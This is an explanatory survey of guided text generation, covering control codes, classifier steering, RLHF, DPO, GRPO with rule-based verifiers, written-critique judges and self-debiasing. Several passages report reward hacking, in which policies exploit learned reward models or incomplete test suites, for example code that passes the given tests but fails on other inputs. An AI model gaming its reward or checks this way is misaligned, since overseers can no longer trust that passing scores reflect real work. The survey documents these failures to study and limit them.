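# Self-Guided and Externally Guided Text Generation in Language Models

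## What makes text generation self-guided or externally guided?

Guided text generation steers a language model's output towards a desired property, such as a civil tone, a correct sum or code that runs. Steering requires information, which can come from people who rate answers, classifiers that imitate those ratings, or tools such as compilers that test answers directly. A growing number of methods instead get this information from the model itself, which criticises, scores or compares its own output. These methods have names like self-refinement, self-correction and self-rewarding, but they vary widely in how independent they are of outside guidance.

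Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for using a model's own feedback. Expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and once a model matches its human supervisors in some domain, their feedback may no longer teach it much. Experiments are needed to test whether the model's own feedback can teach it more, and interpreting them requires knowing which feedback actually came from the model.

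### How a model writes, and what changes its writing

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software typically draws one token in proportion to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. After "You should have", a model might give "read" a probability of 0.3 and "called" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. If x stands for the prompt and y for an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

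p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Because the model samples each token at random, the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Many self-guided methods depend on this variation. They sample several answers and look for the best or most common one.

Prompting changes only the input x. Adding an instruction to be polite shifts every later probability, and the effect ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers inside the model (often billions of them) that produce the probabilities. Engineers adjust the weights to make the tokens of example answers more likely. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it needs no examples to imitate. The model produces attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely.

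Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. With that penalty, the best possible outcome of training has a known form, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, set out:

new p(y | x) = old p(y | x) × exp(r / β) / Z

Here r is the reward for answer y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a courteous reply starts at a probability of 0.2 and earns a reward of 1, every other reply earns 0, and β is 0.5. The courteous reply's weight grows from 0.2 to about 1.48, while the other replies' combined weight stays at 0.8. Dividing by the new total gives the courteous reply a probability of about 0.65, regardless of who supplied r.

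### The control signal and its origin

Researchers who study controllable generation write the general case as p(y | x, c), the probability of an answer y given the prompt x and an additional condition c. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) include the condition at every step, so that each token's probability depends on the text before it and on a set of desired attributes, such as a given sentiment or low toxicity. CTRL, a 2019 model, received such signals during pre-training, according to *Can Language Models Take A Hint?* (2024).

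Comparing methods requires a broader definition of c. Here, c is a *control signal*, meaning any information beyond the task itself that pushes a model's output towards a wanted property. Examples include the label "polite", a critique of a draft, a score of 3 out of 5, a failed program test and a gap between two probabilities. The notation does not specify where c came from.

People nearly always choose the goal, such as civil replies, but methods differ in who or what determines how civil a particular reply is or how to make it more civil. A method is *self-guided* when the model being steered, or a copy of it, computes this control signal for each example. A method is *externally guided* when the signal comes from people, tools, reference answers or a different model. Self-guided methods still depend on some outside input, called the method's *anchor*, even if it is only the sentence that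 states the goal.

### Four axes

The methods differ in four properties: the source of the signal, its form, the point at which it acts, and the anchor.

The nearest source of guidance is the model itself, when the same weights write the answer as *policy* and grade it as *judge*. A slightly more distant source is a copy, such as an earlier version of the model or a running average of its recent weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes averaged copies that serve as teachers for models already in use. Other models, tools and people are more distant still. Distance matters because a nearby source tends to share the model's errors. If the weights encode a wrong date, for example, the model is likely to miss the mistake when it reviews its own answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026)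 concludes from earlier studies that self-correction gets worse when the critic misses the same things as the writer, and that internal feedback cannot identify information the model lacks.

A signal can take the form of text, a score, a *preference pair* (two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better), a probability, or a gradient (a direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers). Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, observe that a score is easy to use in training or token selection but gives little information about what to fix, while text can identify the faulty sentence. Some methods convert one form into another. In one stage of the training procedure that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) present in *Constitutional AI*, a model receives two replies as options (A) and (B), and the probabilities it assigns to the two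 letters become a preference label with a degree of confidence. A signal's form is weak evidence of its source. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists scores, preference pairs, consistency signals and critiques among the feedback that a model can produce with no new contact with its environment, and people can produce most of these too.

Pan and colleagues distinguish three points at which feedback can act: during training, while the model writes, and after a draft is complete. Tayal and colleagues consider this timing the most important distinction and classify their whole field by it rather than by the feedback's source. In their example, a coding agent first uses error messages to repair one patch, without changing its weights. Later, the record of successes and failures is used to retrain the model, so the same messages affect every future task. Their argument is sound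 about the effects of feedback, but it does not settle whether the feedback is correct, for which the source matters. The boundary between use and training has also become less clear, since Niu and colleagues cover many methods that update a model's weights while it is deployed.

Anchors vary widely in size. The self-debiasing method in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) may need only a single keyword for the unwanted trait. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen principles about harmlessness and added worked examples. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 judging examples filtered against human rankings. It also supplied a five-point rubric and a separate, fixed model that wrote new prompts. Some anchors are easy to overlook. The model that criticised itself in Bai and colleagues'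 experiments had already been trained on human preferences for helpfulness, so its critiques drew on those labels too.

The table places eleven methods on the axes and splits Constitutional AI into its two stages. Pan and colleagues describe the first five methods and Self-Refine; He and colleagues describe the last two.

| Method | Class | What computes the signal | Form | When it acts | Anchor or outside tie |
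|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference training (RLHF) | External | Reward model trained on people's choices | Score | Training | Human labels |
| PPLM | External | Attribute classifier | Gradient | During writing | Classifier |
| FUDGE | External | Attribute classifier applied to unfinished text | Probability | During writing | Classifier |
| CRITIC | External | Code interpreter or web search | Text | Between drafts | Tools |
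| STaR | Mixed | Known answer, which selects among the model's own solutions | Pass or fail | Training | Reference answers |
| Self-debiasing | Self | Same weights | Gap between two probabilities | During writing | Description of the unwanted trait |
| Self-Refine | Self | Same weights | Text | Between drafts | Written instructions and examples |
| Constitutional AI, critiques | Self | Same weights | Text | Between drafts, then training | Sixteen principles |
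| Constitutional AI, comparisons | Mixed | Separate feedback model | Preference pair | Training | Principles; human labels for helpfulness |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Self | Same weights | Score, turned into a preference pair | Training | Seed answers, judging examples, rubric |
| TTRL (majority vote) | Self | Same weights, many samples | Pass or fail | Training | Problems with comparable final answers |
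| RLIF (self-certainty) | Self | Same weights | Score for how concentrated the token probabilities are | Training | Set of problems |

### One request, four routes

A customer sends a company an angry message, and the model drafts the reply, "You should have read the manual before wasting our time." The company wants a less hostile reply.

The control signal can come from human judgments. For example, an annotator compares two drafts and marks the milder one. Bai and colleagues describe comparisons of this kind, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or the more harmful of two responses. Because people can't label every future reply, the usual next step is to train a reward model on their choices and use its scores for reinforcement learning. The scores then replace direct human judgments as the control signal.

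With a classifier, no annotator is needed while the model generates text. The classifier could be Perspective API, a service that scores comments for traits such as toxicity. Suppose the model gives "before wasting our time" a probability of 0.6 and "before calling us" 0.4, and the classifier estimates the probability of a civil sentence as 0.1 with the first ending and 0.9 with the second. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06 and 0.36, so after rescaling, the milder ending has a probability of 86%. Perspective API also makes mistakes. Schick and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, on a small sample, in which its toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings.

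In self-critique, the model receives its own draft and an instruction to list anything hostile in it. It might write that the reply blames the customer and treats the question as a nuisance. The model then receives an instruction to rewrite the reply based on that critique, and the customer gets the second version. Self-Refine runs this loop when the model is in use, while Bai and colleagues ran it to produce training data. The critique is the control signal and the instruction is the anchor, though their effects are hard to separate. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and requested a revision directly, their larger models' revisions were nearly as harmless as those made with a critique. Most of the effect in those models seems to have come from the human-written instruction.

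In the last route, the model takes the annotator's place. It writes several replies, grades each against a written scale for civility, and trains on the best and worst as a preference pair. These pairs differ from human-labeled ones only in where the grades come from. Yuan and colleagues train on pairs built this way, but their scale measures general quality.

Now suppose the draft had been sarcastic: "Thank you so much for finally opening the manual." An annotator would probably recognize the sarcasm, but a classifier trained on crude insults might miss it. When the model judges its own draft, whether it detects the sarcasm depends on the same weights that generated the draft. This is the practical reason for asking who or what computed c.

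### Where earlier surveys draw the line

Surveys of this field draw the boundary in different places, so the same method may count as self-guided in one survey and externally guided in another. Pan and colleagues separate human feedback from automated feedback, then divide automated feedback into self-feedback, which comes from the model, and external feedback, which comes from other trained models, tools, knowledge sources or metrics. This division is close to the definition above, but their tables apply it more loosely. They list the language model as the source of feedback for STaR, even though STaR trains only on reasoning that led to the correct answer, and the correct answers come from outside the model.

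In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cover only correction at the time of use and classify it by the information used to produce the feedback. Intrinsic feedback comes from prompting the same model without additional information. External feedback draws on tools, search results, stronger models or the correct answers. Fine-tuned feedback comes from a model trained specifically for the purpose. The paper also considers whether the first draft was as good as the available information allowed, because a poor first draft makes any correction look more effective.

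The two surveys disagree about Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its failures and stores them for later attempts. Pan and colleagues list the language model as the source of feedback. Kamoi and colleagues classify the feedback by experiment. In games and coding tasks, it relies on a game environment or a code interpreter. In one question-answering test, it relies on an exact match with the correct answer, which no real user could provide. The more recent paper *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the underlying signal as either external or internally simulated. Each description fits part of the method, since the model writes the notes itself but often does so in response to an external signal.

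Other classifications mix the axes. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists "external" as a form of feedback alongside textual, scalar and contrastive, although an external signal can be any of those. He and colleagues divide rewards into intrinsic ones, which derive solely from the model, and external ones. They count compilers and proof checkers as external, but also DeepSeekMath-V2, whose rewards come from self-verification. They treat a check as external when checking an answer is easier than producing it, even if a model does the checking.

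Yang and colleagues define self-improvement most broadly. They require autonomy (the loop runs without ongoing human annotation) and continuity (each round builds on the last), but the loop may include teacher models, verifiers, critics and reward models. A model that trains for weeks on compiler feedback therefore counts as improving itself. At the narrow end, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reserves "intrinsic" for feedback that relies only on the model's current knowledge.

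Yang and colleagues' definition suits an engineer whose main expense is annotators. It is less useful for finding out whether a model's own judgments can improve it, because it uses the same term for compiler checks and model judgments. As He and colleagues remark, a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves, whereas a model's judgments change whenever its weights do. Kamoi and colleagues found that some reported successes of self-correction relied on correct answers supplied during the correction loop, and under a loose definition such results count as evidence for self-guidance. The stricter test therefore depends on where the judgment of each example came from.

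The stricter test leaves some methods mixed. Self-Debug, a method for repairing code, combines the model's explanation of its program with the results of running it, so one signal is internal and the other external. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues attribute the harmlessness labels to "the language model itself" in one passage and to "an independent model" shortly afterwards. The feedback model was typically a pretrained model that lacked the later training of the policy it helped to steer, so whether the two count as the same model is a matter of degree. The training set combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. In such cases, the classification applies to each signal rather than to the method as a whole.

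Kamoi and colleagues' fine-tuned category raises a different difficulty. SelFee, one of the methods they review, trained small Llama models on about 178,000 pieces of feedback written by ChatGPT. The models then criticised and revised their own answers. Strictly by the definition, the finished system is self-guided because its own weights compute every critique, but its critiques are based on ChatGPT's judgment.

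## How do people, classifiers and checkers guide a model from outside?

### Labels and classifiers

Much web text already has a label, such as a page address, a forum name or a star rating. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used such labels as *control codes*. They put a code in front of each training sequence, so that their model learned p(x | c), the probability of text x given code c. A user picks the code when generating text. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider with the code for horror stories, and about a satisfied customer with the code for reviews, where it also gave a rating of 4.0.

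CTRL's labels take almost no effort to produce, but training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and adding a new kind of code requires training again. A code also makes the output pick up other traits that the texts from its source share. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) notes that CTRL's samples tend to resemble the data behind the code, and that codes are less useful for avoiding unwanted content such as insults. CTRL uses no score that a model could exploit, but nothing checks whether the text fits the code.

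Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, avoided retraining. Their method, PPLM, starts from Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) × p(x)

The language model supplies p(x), the probability of the text. A separate classifier supplies p(a | x), the probability that the text has attribute a, such as a positive tone. ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still need rescaling to sum to one. The classifier can be tiny. For topics it was a list of words, and for sentiment it was a single layer with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, while the language model had 345 million.

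PPLM applies the rule without changing the model's weights. It instead changes the hidden states, the stored numbers through which earlier text influences later tokens. At each token, it shifts these states three to ten times along the gradient, the direction that raises the attribute's probability fastest, then runs the model again and draws the next token. On their own, these shifts soon produce unnatural text that the classifier wrongly scores highly, so PPLM also pulls the predictions back towards those of the unmodified model.

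Human raters judged 11% of plain GPT-2's passages to be on the requested topic. Shifting the model's hidden states raised this to 47%, and choosing the best of several samples generated this way raised it to 52%. Attack strings made GPT-2 produce toxic text 64% of the time, and steering cut that rate to under 5%. Steering helped much less on ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, where it lowered toxicity rates from 8 to 12% to 4 to 10%.

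A simpler option is to leave the hidden states alone and multiply the output probabilities directly, as Yang and Klein (2021) do in *FUDGE*. Suppose a company's reply to a customer has reached "Your question is", and only three next words are possible:

| Next word | Model's probability | Classifier's probability of a civil reply | Product, rescaled | Product with the classifier cubed, rescaled |
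|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| silly | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| fair | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Multiplying by the classifier's probability nearly eliminates "silly", but "odd" remains the most likely word because its initial probability was so much higher. Krause and colleagues therefore raise the classifier's probability to a power above 1. With a power of 3, "fair" becomes the most likely word.

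The classifier has to estimate from a fragment whether the finished reply will be civil. Yang and Klein trained theirs by cutting labelled texts after every token and giving each fragment the label of the whole text. To save time, they scored only the 200 most likely next tokens. They state that their method, FUDGE, can't guarantee the desired attribute. One test was to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned model 21% and PPLM never. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, which mainly shows how narrow the automatic checker was.

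GeDi gets the classifier's column from a second, smaller language model trained with control codes. This model predicts the next word twice, once under a code for civil text and once under a code for rude text. If "fair" has a probability of 0.18 under the first code and 0.02 under the second, and the text so far fits both equally, the probability of civil text is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.9. Two runs cover the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier needs a run for every candidate word. Biases shared by both codes also cancel out, so a model trained on film reviews can overrate "cinematic" under both with little effect on the ratio. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM and 0.060 for the unguided model.

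In *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022) returned to ready-made classifiers and applied one to only the 100 most likely next words. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. At least one continuation was toxic for 43% of prompts with plain GPT-2, 40% with PPLM, 11% with GeDi and 3% with their method. They measured toxicity with a different classifier from the one that steered the text, which makes the result more credible, but toxic text that both classifiers miss would still go uncounted.

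A classifier needs labelled examples for training, and after that it mainly needs computing time. It covers only its own attribute, so a civility classifier won't detect a wrong refund date in a polite reply. Its errors matter more as the steering gets stronger, because the model becomes more likely to produce text that the classifier overrates. Reweighting the language model's word probabilities limits this somewhat, because a word that starts with almost no probability usually stays unlikely.

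### From human choices to a reward model

Helpfulness is hard to define, but people can usually say which of two answers is more helpful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used such comparisons to train InstructGPT. Earlier researchers had applied the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to summaries, and OpenAI extended it to general requests. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, on which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt in a dataset of 33,000, and each ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs to compare.

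The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of word probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An answer that scores 2 has a 0.73 probability of beating one that scores 1. For every labelled pair, training lowers the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the winner and l the loser. The loss is 0.31 when the winner is one point ahead and 1.31 when it is one point behind, so pairs scored in the wrong order produce the largest corrections. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change neither the probabilities nor the losses.

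The policy then writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from where it started. It is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become since the start. For an answer that is now ten times as likely, that logarithm is about 2.3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from narrowing to a single high-scoring answer.

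Human comparisons can cover qualities that no rule captures, such as tact, but they are expensive and noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and a labeller in a hurry may miss a factual error in a fluent answer. The larger risk is that the reward model, which later scores millions of answers no labeller has read, will score some of them wrongly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens then. Because enough human labels would have cost too much, they let a large reward model play the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models and graded the results with the large one. The small model's score kept climbing. The large model's score, which counted as the truth, rose, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning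 it followed the curve

R = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL drift, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty did not raise the true score attainable at a given drift. It worked like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

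More labels help, but the gains grow slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting with answers of random quality, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted drift. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that the drift limit should grow in step with log M, because a tighter limit leaves information in the labels unused and a looser one makes the policy more likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

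Both experiments replaced human labellers with a model whose judgments were correct by definition. They therefore show how a policy exploits places where the reward model disagrees with the labellers, but not how it exploits the labellers' own mistakes.

### Preferences without a separate reward model

RLHF keeps several large models running at once and needs fresh samples throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves. They start from the known form of the best policy under a drift penalty, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(r / β) and divided by Z. Solving that equation for the reward gives

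r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z term is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

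The first logarithm is positive if the preferred answer y_w has become more likely than it was under the starting model, and the second is positive if the rejected answer y_l has. Each logarithm, multiplied by the drift penalty's strength β, acts as that answer's implied reward. σ converts the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a labeller would choose y_w, and −log makes the loss small when that probability is high.

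Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.5. The difference between the logarithms, multiplied by β, becomes 0.69. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implied rewards are more wrong, so pairs already in the right order have less influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

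DPO saves computing but still needs labelled preference pairs, though a model can supply the labels. It also doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality and found that the over-optimisation curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO-style methods. Smaller models, and models allowed to drift less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

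### Answers that a program can check

Mathematical answers and code can be checked more directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with two rules. The accuracy rule rewarded final answers that matched the known answer and programs that passed test cases. The format rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

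A reward of 1 for a correct answer means little until one knows how often the model gets that question right anyway. The older algorithm, PPO, estimates this with a second model about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one against the group:

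advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has much more weight. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. It also limits how much any single update can gain from changing the probabilities, and adds a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model.

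When all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO that keeps only groups containing both correct and incorrect answers. It also drops the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

GRPO works with any source of reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, sampled 64 responses per question and raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. When only the final answer is rewarded, every token in a response gets the same advantage, even those in a mistaken step that didn't make the final answer wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step of the reasoning, so that a token's advantage depends on the steps that follow it.

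Each check takes little computation, but somebody has to collect questions with known answers or write the tests, and the model being trained has to make many attempts. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. The accuracy rule checks only the result. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and neither rule penalised that. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance.

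A policy can exploit a verifier wherever the check is incomplete, for instance by writing a program that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. DeepSeek still considered rules safer than learned reward models, which it avoided for reasoning tasks because policies had learned to exploit them in large training runs. It had to use reward models for general requests, including one for helpfulness trained on labels from its own DeepSeek-V3 model. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to the same kind of exploitation.

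### Written feedback

Written comments can explain errors that a failed test only detects, but some training algorithms can't use them without further processing, as Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods. That processing often reduces a comment to a verdict. For some problems that its rules couldn't grade, for example, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked for a written analysis followed by "correct" or "incorrect". It kept only the answers judged correct as training examples.

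A judge model can choose the better of two answers even when its analysis is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that critique both answers before choosing. One judge correctly preferred the first of two answers on the causes of the French Revolution, but called both factually correct and missed the errors that a human critic had found in the second. The critique was flawed in 26% of the correct choices made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those made by a small specialised judge. This mismatch was rare in mathematics, because a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number. With only two options, a guess is right half the time, so training that rewards only the choice also rewards bad critiques.

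Wang and colleagues therefore used critiques that people had written about the same pairs of answers. A judge received a reward of 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and a bonus if its critique made largely the same main points as the human one. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, became better judges with this reward than with a reward for the choice alone.

Another model has to decide whether two critiques make the same points, which proved easier than judging a critique unaided. On a small sample of 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it assessed critiques directly and 86% when it compared them with the human version. However, training tended towards reward hacking when the bonus depended only on how many of the human critic's points the judge had covered, presumably because a longer list of complaints covers more points.

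Critiques from people are the most informative of these signals but among the most expensive, and most existing datasets record only which answer was preferred. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict the reward a judge's critique would have earned, and used its predictions where no human critique existed. The resulting judges did about as well as judges trained with human critiques throughout. The predictor needed continual updating because it became less accurate as training changed the critiques it had to score.

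## How can a model steer its own words as it writes?

A language model's pretraining data includes large amounts of rude, dull and mistaken text, and the model's predictions reflect how that text differs from better writing. Some self-guided methods use this information by comparing two of the model's predictions for the next word. Others have the model evaluate its draft, then adjust its hidden states to improve the evaluation. Still others have the model generate explicit controls, such as a token that triggers a search.

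### Comparing two predictions

A model can only avoid a trait that it can recognise. Schick and colleagues call this ability *self-diagnosis* and measured it with a yes-or-no question. They put a text x in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the model's probabilities for the next word:

p(trait | x) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the estimated chance of a threat is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, even though both words were unlikely.

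The test covered six traits, including toxicity, threats and profanity. For each trait, it used the 10,000 GPT-2 sentences that Perspective API rated most likely to have the trait and the 10,000 rated least likely. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, classified 72.7% correctly on average, and the largest T5 model, with 11 billion, reached 87.3%. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. Leaving out borderline sentences made the task easier than classifying ordinary text. T5 was classifying another model's sentences, so only the GPT-2 results come close to literal self-diagnosis.

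A model could use this ability to discard bad drafts, but that wastes effort if nearly every draft is bad. The self-debiasing method works on each word instead. The model predicts the next word w once after the text x, and once after the same text with an introduction that invites the unwanted trait, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:". The difference between the two predictions is

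Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | invitation, x)

Rude words become more likely after the invitation, so their Δ is negative. The method multiplies each word's ordinary probability by a factor α and rescales the results:

new p(w | x) ∝ α × p(w | x)

α = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0, and α = exp(λ × Δ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0

The constant λ sets how strongly the method punishes a negative difference. Suppose the reply to the angry customer has again reached "Your question is", with three possible next words and λ at 10:

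| Next word | Ordinary probability | After the invitation | Δ | α | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 1 | 0.68 |
| silly | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| fair | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 | 1 | 0.27 |

"Silly" drops from 0.30 to 0.05. The other two words gain only from the rescaling, so "odd" is still 2.5 times as likely as "fair", although the invitation made "fair" much less likely. The method suppresses bad words but doesn't favour good ones. It also has little effect on rare words, because it subtracts probabilities. An insult with a probability of 0.001 normally and 0.01 after the invitation has a Δ of −0.009, so it keeps 91% of its weight.

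Schick and colleagues invite the trait instead of asking for polite text because the language models of the time often misunderstood negation. A text introduced as "not racist" is also likely to relate to racism, so that introduction would steer the output toward the topic. Their approach leaves most words alone and can handle several traits at once by using each word's lowest Δ.

They tested it on 1,225 prompts that tend to make many models produce toxic text. Perspective API rated 61.1% of GPT2-XL's continuations as toxic. Self-debiasing lowered this to 45.7% with λ at 10 and to 29.5% with λ at 100. Banning 403 words did about as well as the weaker setting, at 44.5%. The stronger setting made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 17.5 to 21.4. However, people who read continuations of 100 prompts found the self-debiased ones slightly more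 fluent than the ordinary ones. They judged 19.7% of the self-debiased continuations toxic, compared with 39.0% of the ordinary ones.

Self-debiasing sometimes had no effect. With λ at 10, the model continued a prompt quoting a death threat with exactly the same threatening text as without self-debiasing. In a separate test of stereotypes, the method reduced the overall bias of three models but increased it for sexual orientation in all three. That test compares pairs of nearly identical sentences, and sometimes both are insulting, so comparing them reveals little.

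*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether models understand the traits they are supposed to avoid. The study put the self-diagnosis question to chat models from 2022 and 2023. Llama2-7B-Chat was good at spotting biased answers but also labelled more than 90% of unbiased ones as biased. This suggests that such models react to words associated with bias, whether or not the text is biased.

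The study also tried three ways of prompting models to avoid bias on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown", while others state the answer in the text. With one of the prompts, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the first kind rose from 36% to 90%. On the second kind it fell from 77% to 17%, because the model now answered "unknown" 77% of the time. The benchmark's bias score hid this failure. For the second kind of question, it is

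bias score = 2 × (biased answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The formula leaves out every "unknown" answer, so a model can refuse to answer most questions and still appear nearly unbiased. Yang and colleagues tested instructions. Schick and colleagues' self-debiasing compares probabilities instead, but it has the same weakness if harmless words about a social group become more likely after the invitation. The toxicity tests could not have revealed this weakness because an open-ended continuation has no correct answer.

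### Amplifying the prompt

The same kind of contrast can strengthen a wanted trait. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted a technique from image generation that makes a model follow its prompt more closely. They started with a formula like the one for classifier guidance, in which c is the prompt, w the text to be written and γ the strength of the guidance:

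new p(w | c) ∝ p(w) × p(c | w)^γ

The factor p(c | w) measures how well the text fits the prompt, which would normally call for a classifier. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(w | c) / p(w), and a language model can compute both of these by reading the text with and without the prompt. Substituting gives

new p(w | c) ∝ p(w | c)^γ / p(w)^(γ − 1)

or, for each token, with all probabilities also depending on the answer so far,

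log new p(w) = log p(w) + γ × [log p(w | c) − log p(w)] + constant

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary prompting, and a higher value amplifies the prompt's effect. Image models need special training to work without a prompt, but language models can already do so because they learn from text fragments that can start anywhere in a document.

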